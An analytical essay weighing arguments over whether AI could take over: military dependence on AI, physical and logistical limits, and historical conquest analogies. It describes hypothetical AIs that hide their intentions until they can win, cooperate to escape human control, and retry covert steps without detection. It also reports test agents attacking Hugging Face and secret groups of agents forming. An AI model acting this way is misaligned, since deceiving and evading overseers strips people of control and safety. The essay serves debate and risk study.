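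Each of these steps could be a sensible response to a real threat, so the argument doesn't require anyone to be foolish or to help a plot. Rivalry between countries wouldn't necessarily keep the AIs in check either. Developers would probably train the systems in broadly similar ways, and if this gave systems on both sides the goal of escaping human control, they might cooperate against both governments even though their final goals differed.

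Cotra also considers a single company pulling ahead. The leading AI companies are now only a few months apart, but if AI greatly sped up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability. Other companies' systems might then be no defence against the leading company's AI, and governments would have to rely on that same AI for protection.

The comparison with cars also shows a gap in the argument. Police have depended on cars for a century, but officers still drive them and can refuse to. An army could likewise depend on AI for defence and still require people to agree before it attacks anyone. Dependence on AI removes the need for human accomplices only if no one is left who can refuse. Cotra's reasons for expecting armies to need AI are not yet reasons to expect them to give up every human veto.

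One reply is that vetoes are slow, and an army that keeps them may lose to one that doesn't. *Takeover Not Required*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay that uses critical infrastructure as its example, criticises optimists for recommending pleasant strategies that would not work. MIRI advises readers to look at the world as it is and "play the video forward" without adding convenient miracles. This is a good test, but people who apply it to armed forces may disagree about what would happen next.

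### Steckler's objection

Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer who now works at the research organisation GovAI, thinks the military changes very slowly. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026), he distinguishes three ways an AI might overcome armed forces. It could take control of their weapons, build its own, or get the forces not to fight. He thinks each is much harder than people who worry about takeover suppose.

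Software cannot reach most existing weapons. The United States has more than 2 million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and people operate and guard the military's equipment, which is mostly disconnected from the internet. Steckler once commanded a company with about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and small arms. He says a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. This is a serious problem for arguments based only on the number of AI copies, because 320 million copies are no better than one at operating a tank they can't connect to.

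An AI would also depend on people to keep armed forces from fighting. In Steckler's account, it would use threats or persuasion to get leaders to order their forces to stand down, and the forces would then have to comply. Soldiers in Moscow and Seoul did less than their leaders wanted, but they were holding back from attacking their fellow citizens. An order to stand down is easier to obey, so these cases are only moderately good evidence that troops would ignore one.

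An AI that built its own weapons would not need soldiers or their equipment, but it would need factories and materials, so its bottleneck would be logistical instead of social. Kaveh (2026), in *Why AI Won’t Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, objects that stories of this kind treat the physical world as if it could be hacked like a computer. Moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and somebody may notice.

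So the argument that AI labour could replace human accomplices depends heavily on armed forces automating themselves first. Steckler doubts that they will do so quickly or completely. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, and the country's nuclear command system used floppy disks from the 1970s until 2019.

### What armed forces have adopted so far

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a longer study from the Carnegie Endowment, adds support to Steckler's case about speed. He draws on interviews and his own service to describe eight kinds of barrier to military adoption of AI, from technical problems to bureaucracy and culture. In 2023 the US government launched Replicator, a programme to supply several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline in August 2025 it had supplied only hundreds, most of them a model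 that costs about $100,000 and had performed poorly in Ukraine. Officials who worked on the programme blamed bureaucratic hurdles. Simpler changes have also been slow, such as a new fitness test that took the Army 12 years.

Drones have changed the war in Ukraine, and both sides make millions of unmanned systems a year. Steckler reports that all of them still need at least one human pilot, and many need a whole crew. Software that lets drones coordinate with each other is still immature. But AI-assisted navigation has raised the share of drones that reach their targets from roughly 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, each pilot reaches five times as many targets. A force with such drones could therefore do the same work with far fewer people, though it would still need some. That might help a human ruler with some loyal pilots more than an AI with none.

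AI has spread much faster in desk work. The US military's Maven system uses AI to help identify targets. An official quoted by Steckler said that older AI had raised Maven's capacity from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and that adding Anthropic's model Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days of the 2026 war in Iran, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. Maven's reported capacity is almost 15 times that rate, so identifying targets has apparently sped up much more than physically striking them.

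Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, is more alarming. It describes armed forces increasingly using AI to direct weapons "with minimal human oversight", whereas Steckler emphasises how much the pilots still do. The two accounts can both be true if people still operate the weapons but AI increasingly influences where they are aimed.

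The number of people involved may be a poor guide to how much they could prevent, because people who are able to refuse may lack the time and information to decide whether they should. If 100 officers split 5,000 targets over an eight-hour day, each would have just under ten minutes to check a target. With 20 officers, each would have less than two. Maven's real staffing may be quite different. The soldiers in Seoul could see that they were facing elected lawmakers, while an officer checking a list of targets may know only what the system displays.

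The Pentagon is trying to speed up its adoption of AI. Its 2026 strategy calls for an "AI-first" force, and War on the Rocks reports that over 18 months the Pentagon removed many of the barriers to adoption that did not require a change in the law. But the article warns that without more staff, computing infrastructure and clear policies, AI use will stay confined to a few early-adopter offices. It also questions whether the Pentagon can evaluate these systems before deploying them. The newest evidence supports Steckler on how far AI has spread, and gives Cotra some support on the direction of adoption and the pressure to hurry.

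### Whether slow adoption will last

Steckler's own research suggests a reason not to rely too much on slow adoption, since the army it describes is at peace or in a limited war. Steckler thinks a total war with an equal such as China would lower most of the barriers, because politicians, officers and officials would have a strong reason to change. Ukrainian leaders at first resisted the small piloted drones that are now central to the war, but gave way when troops at the front needed them. But he expects some technical and industrial problems to remain however urgent the need. For example, the United States still lacks substitutes for the Chinese components in cheap drones, and a war might be over before it had them.

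The other reason is that armies can be slow to abandon a mistake. From 2014 the US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. The pairing did not work well, and some units deployed to combat without their Shadows, but the programme continued until 2025. Officers gained little by reporting failure, and Steckler recalls that his squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the project. The same habits that slow an army's adoption of AI could therefore also delay the removal of a system that turned out to be untrustworthy.

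Moreover, most of this evidence is American, whereas Cotra's argument is about competition between militaries. The army that automates fastest may influence how quickly others automate more than a hesitant army does. Steckler could answer that most large armies have their own bureaucracies and shortages, and that Russia and Ukraine have not yet managed to remove human operators from their drones, despite strong incentives to do so.

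### Paid and deceived helpers

An AI might not need automated armies if it could hire or mislead enough people, as Cold Takes suggests. Past frauds give this some support. Madoff's back-office staff produced false statements for years, and Wirecard's auditor accepted papers that turned out to be worthless. A helper who doesn't know the purpose of the work has no reason to refuse it, and most workers on the Manhattan Project did not know they were building a bomb.

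Deception works best, however, when the task looks ordinary. Someone can rent an office or type up an account without learning what it is for. It is harder to hide from a soldier that he is blockading a parliament, and his refusal matters most at that moment. Paid and deceived helpers could therefore replace willing accomplices in much of the preparation for a plot, but they are less promising as substitutes for people who must use force openly. Deceived helpers can also change their minds when they learn the truth, as Theranos's laboratory staff did.

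### Multiplying the steps

Steckler argues that the whole scenario is improbable because many unlikely things would all have to happen, though he does not call any single obstacle insurmountable. This argument is sound as long as the steps do not tend to happen together.

Suppose an AI takeover requires three things: armed forces hand over most of their weapons to AI, other essential services hand over most of their work, and the people overseeing AI come to rely on AI for their information. If each has a 20% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

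But the same pressure to rely on AI could cause all three steps. Suppose there is a 20% chance that this pressure will be strong, in which case each step has an 80% chance of happening. If the pressure is weak, each has a 5% chance. Within each case, the steps are independent.

| Pressure to rely on AI | Chance of this case | Chance of each step | Chance of all three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 20% | 80% | 51.2% |
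| Weak | 80% | 5% | 0.0125% |
| **Overall** | 100% | 20% | 10.25% |

Each step still has an overall chance of 20%, because 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. But the chance of all three has risen from 0.8% to about 10%, which is nearly 13 times as high. Multiplying separate estimates for each step would miss this increase. The correct method is to multiply the chance of the first step by the chance of the second *given the first*, and then by the chance of the third given the first two.

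Dependence between steps can also favour the sceptic. If the first step alarmed people so much that the chances of the second and third each fell to 5%, the chance of all three would be 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.05%. Steckler expects something like this, since the physical obstacles would take a long time to overcome and the world would become more alert to AI risks in the meantime. In Cotra's argument, by contrast, a threat from one AI system leads people to rely more on another. Both reactions are plausible, and they could happen at the same time in different institutions.

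The chance that every step succeeds can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, however closely the steps are linked. If Steckler could show that a single necessary step was almost impossible, he would not need to multiply the probabilities. His three routes also complicate the calculation, because an AI would need only one of them to work.

### How much work, and how soon

Cotra and Steckler disagree about how much coercive and essential work people will hand over to AI, and how soon. They may not disagree much about today's armed forces, since Cotra is describing a future in which institutions have handed over far more work to AI, and Steckler accepts that poorly controlled AI in the military is already dangerous.

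Coercive work is what soldiers, police and guards do. Essential work keeps a society running, such as producing food and electricity and maintaining the computers that AI itself needs. A ruler or an AI that had automated only coercive work could win a battle but would still depend on technicians, who might refuse to work. If it had automated only essential work, it could cause great harm by stopping that work, but people would still have the weapons. Past plotters needed human help with both, so the social bottleneck disappears completely only if people have handed most of both kinds of work to AI.

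If very capable AI arrives while human crews still operate nearly all weapons, it will face most of the obstacles Steckler describes, but a patient system would wait. In the default case in Cold Takes, the AIs mostly behave well while people give them more and more work, and they try to take over only when they can win. Slow adoption would then delay the danger, but the delay would help only if people used it to learn which systems they could trust, or decided to keep doing some of the work themselves.

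It is also disputed whether developers intend to keep humans in charge. *Being Against Handoverism* (Mowshowitz, 2026) asks how far the plans of Anthropic and other AI companies amount to letting AI systems take charge for good reasons. Mowshowitz grants that most of the companies and their leaders do not want this, but he thinks they have no better plan. The only less bad alternative that he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI. If he is right, developers and governments might themselves choose to make the largest handover, and the Army's slow purchasing rules would offer little protection against it.

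## How far better planning overcomes limits of time, material and information

Even an AI system that needed no human helpers would be limited by the time, materials and information available to it. The programmer George Hotz runs a company that makes hardware about as complex as a mobile phone. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he points out that suppliers send the wrong part, a cheap shipment from China spends three weeks on a boat, and a factory needs three months to make a chip even though people do hardly any of the work. A cleverer planner could order the right part sooner and pay for air freight, but Hotz sees no way to speed up the chip's production.

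### Marginal returns to intelligence

Economists call the extra output from one more unit of labour, land or capital its marginal return. Amodei applies this idea to intelligence in *Machines of Loving Grace*. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, a project may gain little from more intelligence if it is short of something else it needs.

Amodei suggests five things that can limit what intelligence can achieve. Cells grow and machines run only so fast. The necessary data may not exist, as in particle physics, where theorists have more ideas than accelerators can test. Some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and governments restrict what anyone can do. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics.

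*(Artificial) Intelligence saturation and the future of work* builds a similar idea into an economic model. Physical resources and intelligence complement each other in the model, so the returns to intelligence level off however fast AI grows. A simple formula of the same type shows why. If P is the amount of physical resources and I the amount of intelligence, let output be

Y = 2PI / (P + I).

With P fixed at 1, raising I from 1 to 2 raises output from 1 to 1.33. Raising I to 10 gives 1.82, and raising it to 1,000 gives just under 2. Output cannot reach 2 unless P grows.

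The ceiling comes from assuming that intelligence and physical resources can't replace each other. If intelligence could fully replace physical resources, as in Y = (P + I)/2, output would rise without limit as intelligence grew. Amodei's view lies between the two formulas. He expects other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first, but thinks it will increasingly get around them, for example by replacing animal experiments with faster laboratory methods or by helping to build a bigger accelerator.

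A medical example shows how planning can get round a limit. Suppose exactly one of 1,024 blood samples is infected, and a test that takes a week can check a mixture of samples. Testing the samples one at a time will take about ten years on average. Testing a mixture of half the remaining samples each week will take ten weeks, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves one. A planner with enough equipment can finish in one week by running all ten tests at once. The planner numbers the samples in binary and makes one mixture for each digit position, containing the samples with a 1 in that position. But each test has only two possible results, so no plan can guarantee an answer with fewer than ten tests. Finishing in less than a week would require a faster test.

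The AI researcher François Chollet thinks intelligence has a limit, much as the blood-sample problem has a limit of ten tests. In posts quoted by the economics blog Noahpinion, he compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which eventually changes it very little. He accepts that individual people are still some way from the limit. The blood-sample problem fits this view as long as the test stays the same. A planner who invented a test with more than two possible results could need fewer than ten, so a limit on how well anyone can perform a task doesn't always limit how well they can achieve its purpose.

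Amodei offers some evidence that biology still has a lot to gain from intelligence. The gene-editing technique CRISPR comes from a bacterial immune system that biologists had known about since the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could edit genes. He also notes that the same few researchers often make several major discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. He thinks a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The delay with CRISPR does suggest that good ideas were scarce, though an idea can look obvious afterwards, and biologists had much better tools by the time they thought of using CRISPR this way.

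Amodei describes AI that works with people's consent, and most of his ways around the limits depend on that consent. An AI planning in secret can't ask a government for a particle accelerator. Scott Alexander makes a similar assumption in *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten. He measures superintelligence by whether an AI could achieve a century of technological progress in a year *if* somebody gave it control of resources such as laboratories and factories. An AI willing to break the law would escape some of the human restrictions on Amodei's list, but it would have to hide from the people who enforce them, and hiding usually takes time and materials.

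### Power, tools and slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor think that discussions of AI risk pay too much attention to intelligence. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that power, the ability to change one's environment, is what matters, and that human power comes mainly from technology. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can do far more. In a newsletter of the same name, they add that AI is itself one of these technologies. Better AI can therefore strengthen the people defending against a plot as well as the plotter.

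Their essay also argues that powerful technologies spread slowly. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station, because they had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work first. Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software to predict individuals' futures, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A more complex tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

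*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, replies that slow adoption is evidence about institutions and very little evidence about AI. People had to work out how to use earlier machines, but an AI system can use tools itself and hire both people and other AIs. The essay grants that the world's most powerful people are not its cleverest, but points out that they hire clever people. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes a stronger view held by many AI researchers, that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived, whereas electricity took decades.

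The reply is right that an electric motor could not redesign a factory and an AI system might. But the system would still need the owner's permission and money, and builders would have to move the walls. AI could remove most of the delay in planning, but much less of the delay in carrying out the plans.

Slow diffusion also protects against harm less than it slows economic growth. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were copies of an unreleased model that was taking a test, although Narayanan and Kapoor write that both benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, rather than when developers create it. Slow diffusion should protect people better against an attempt to take physical control of a country, which would need AI almost everywhere, than against a plot carried out entirely in software, which may need it in only a few places.

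Narayanan and Kapoor say the outside limits would remain even if AI systems learned to improve their own design, but they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if this happens. In a published talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as self-improving AI. This exception is important because many takeover threat models are about what happens after such a break.

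### Chess and the physical world

We can be confident that a much stronger chess player will beat us without knowing which moves they will make. Kaveh, a physicist and science fiction writer, argues that people who predict extinction from AI wrongly apply the same reasoning to the physical world. Once they have established that a misaligned superintelligence is possible, they assume it would find a way to kill everyone. Their scenarios therefore contain tens of thousands of words on computer science and only two or three vague paragraphs on how the AI does this.

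Kaveh's main example is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others. In its worse ending, a superintelligent system called Consensus-1 kills humanity in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels. Kaveh accepts that machines could become better than the best humans at almost everything, but doubts that they could finish such a large project so soon or in secret.

The contrary view starts from what happened when computers took over other tasks. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from MIRI, describes how AI went from losing to the weakest professional Go players to beating the strongest in about a year. One program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and overtook human players within days. This is good evidence that AI is not limited to human ability. It is less useful for judging how fast an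 AI could build factories, because AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games inside a computer, where a game takes moments and losing does no harm.

Kaveh's argument is strongest against an AI that starts with almost nothing and has little time. It is weaker against *AI 2027*, where the AI builds its factories openly, with help from governments that believe it is on their side. The scenario gets past the logistical bottleneck by assuming years of human cooperation, and that assumption may be its weakest point.

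Kaveh also complains that these scenarios require an AI to predict the unpredictable. Intelligence may not help much with this. Suppose small errors in a forecast double every day, and the forecast becomes useless after ten days, when they have grown about a thousandfold. Measuring the starting conditions twice as accurately would add one day, and a thousand times as accurately would add only ten. Still, a planner that can't predict events can prepare for several outcomes and react faster than its opponents, as good generals do.

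Political events may be less chaotic than this, but they may also leave less room for improvement than chess does. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do much better than trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because the best forecasters are already nearly as accurate as the available information allows. *AI is not normal technology* argues that this prediction is failing, citing a projection by the Forecasting Research Institute that language models will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. But matching them, even sooner than that, would not give AI the superiority that computers have in chess, and a planner that forecasts a coup as well as an expert would still often be wrong.

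### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

A small force with limited resources can conquer an empire. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, and by August 1521 he had defeated the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro set out against the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque captured ports in the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand Europeans. Kokotajlo argues from these cases that a small AI could take over the world without overwhelming technology.

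Kokotajlo accepts that the invaders' weapons helped, but doubts that they were enough. He thinks 500 local warriors would not have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment, trained them and left. He suggests they would have lacked the invaders' strategic and diplomatic cunning, which came from experience. Pizarro seized the Inca emperor at a meeting, much as Cortés had taken the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace. The Incas had never faced this tactic and did not expect it.

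Historians such as Matthew Restall put more weight on epidemics and on divisions among the peoples the Spaniards fought. Kokotajlo's own figures show how much the divisions mattered, since Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies in the final assault on the Aztec capital. Many of the allies resented Aztec rule and had their own reasons to fight. Cortés got a large army by persuading other people to supply it, which is a social achievement.

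Disease also helped, though it is hard to say how much. Smallpox killed people on all sides in Mexico, and Pizarro arrived during an epidemic and a civil war. After readers pressed this point, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might happen only in times of chaos, but he withdrew this caveat after reading three history books. His best evidence against it is Afonso, since neither plague nor civil war explains the Portuguese victories. But Afonso also relied on local allies, received more support from home than the Spaniards did, and wanted to hold ports rather than rule empires. He failed to capture Aden in 1513, which left the Red Sea trade route open.

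Kokotajlo argues that he did not pick the successes out of many failures, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. That answers part of the objection, but other Spanish expeditions did fail. In 1520 the governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés with a force about twice the size of Cortés's. Cortés defeated Narváez and recruited the survivors. Eight years later Narváez led some 300 men into Florida, and only four members of the expedition reached Mexico alive.

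The comparison with Narváez suggests that Cortés's skill mattered, but that it worked together with opportunity, much as intelligence and physical resources do in the output formula. Cortés needed peoples who were ready to rebel, and an emperor people would obey even when he was a hostage. The nearest equivalent for an AI would be a world of rival governments and companies, each hoping to use it against the others. Kokotajlo imagines something similar, in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them and the advisers become the real rulers.

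Despite their early victories, the Spanish did not secure their rule over Peru until 1572, 40 years after Pizarro arrived. In that time a puppet emperor rebelled and the conquerors fought one another. But neither the Aztecs nor the Incas had the time or information to unite against the newcomers. Today's governments have had years of public warnings about AI, though it is uncertain whether they would do better against one.

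### What AI agents can finish in 2026

AI systems have improved fastest at long tasks whose results a computer can check. In 2025 AI agents became able to complete software tasks that take a programmer hours, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post marking a year since the book of the same title. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, according to a note by Narayanan. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry, the study of arrangements of points and shapes. Software and mathematics can both involve very long chains of reasoning, but tests or a proof checker can find a mistake without waiting for anything in the outside world.

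Companies are producing code faster, but their overall speed has not increased as much. Narayanan says they release software only moderately faster, and that the benefits to users are unclear. He expects AI to take over any task that somebody can specify, while people keep the essential work between those tasks, which is hard to specify. His evidence comes from companies where people remain in charge. A group of AI agents without human managers might avoid some of these delays, but it would also lose whatever the managers contribute.

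Progress looks slower when success is a matter of judgement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents do research and write it up, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. This was only one test, and developers are rapidly improving these agents. Narayanan accepts in his note that their weaknesses in creativity and judgement might soon disappear, but he thinks the slower pace of organisations will last longer.

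In science, AI does very well where people have already collected the data. *AI is not normal technology* reports that DeepMind's AlphaFold raised the accuracy of predicting protein shapes from about 40% to about 90%. AlphaFold saved biologists many experiments, but it learned from structures that laboratories had spent decades working out. A planner facing a problem for which nobody has collected the data would not have this advantage. The laboratory trials with novices, and the agents that rarely chose the right next experiment, also suggest that AI helps less when the work is physical and the next step is unclear.

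Self-driving cars show that slow and dangerous feedback can delay superhuman performance without preventing it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare them with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and other board games in hours by playing against itself. The cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because their developers could not let them learn by crashing. Kapoor and colleagues now describe self-driving cars as safer than human drivers.

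### One correct attempt or many quiet ones

A failed attempt can badly hurt a plotter's chances if it exposes the plot, even though a plotter does not care about safety as a car maker does. How much intelligence helps therefore depends on whether the plotter can fail without being detected and try again.

Suppose each attempt at some step succeeds with probability p, and each failed attempt has a probability d of exposing the plot and ending it. If the attempts are independent and the planner can keep trying, its overall chance S is

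S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S.

The first term is success at the first attempt. The second is a failure that nobody notices, after which the planner is back where it started. Solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If p is 10%, a planner that is always caught after a failure has a 10% chance overall. Its chance rises to about 53% if one failure in ten leads to exposure, and to about 92% if one in a hundred does. A planner with poor judgement can therefore do well if nobody is watching closely. The formula understates the advantage of repeated attempts because it assumes that the planner learns nothing from its failures, though it can also overstate that advantage, since a failure may alert the defenders without revealing who was responsible.

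The OpenAI agents had some of this advantage in 2026. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that several secret groups of agents formed over the summer, and that each was wiped out and then started again. The agents could try again after failing because OpenAI kept running its tests. Yoon had no second chance to impose martial law. Cortés got another chance after the Aztecs drove him from their capital with heavy losses in 1520, but only because the city of Tlaxcala took him in.

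A planner that has only one attempt could rehearse in a simulation. AlphaZero did this successfully because the rules of a board game are completely known. A simulation of a coup would have to include the officers' choices, which are much harder to know. A more intelligent planner can learn more from the available evidence, but a rehearsal based on wrong guesses could make a bad plan look reliable.

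Uneven abilities make a single attempt even riskier. Alexander thinks AI systems that beat human experts will often be far better than humans in some respects and foolish in others. Such a system can find and work around its weaknesses if it can try again, but when every step of a plan must succeed the first time, it may learn of a weakness only when the plan fails.

A takeover would probably include steps of both kinds. An AI might be able to search software for weak points many times without being noticed, but an open seizure of power would be hard to repeat. Suppose the quiet stage has a 92% chance of success and the open stage 10%, giving the whole plan about a 9% chance. Making the quiet stage certain would raise the plan's chance only to 10%, while doubling the open stage's chance would raise it to about 18%. In this example, better planning would help most at the stage where the AI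 had the least opportunity to practise. Steckler's doubts about overcoming armed forces concern the same stage.
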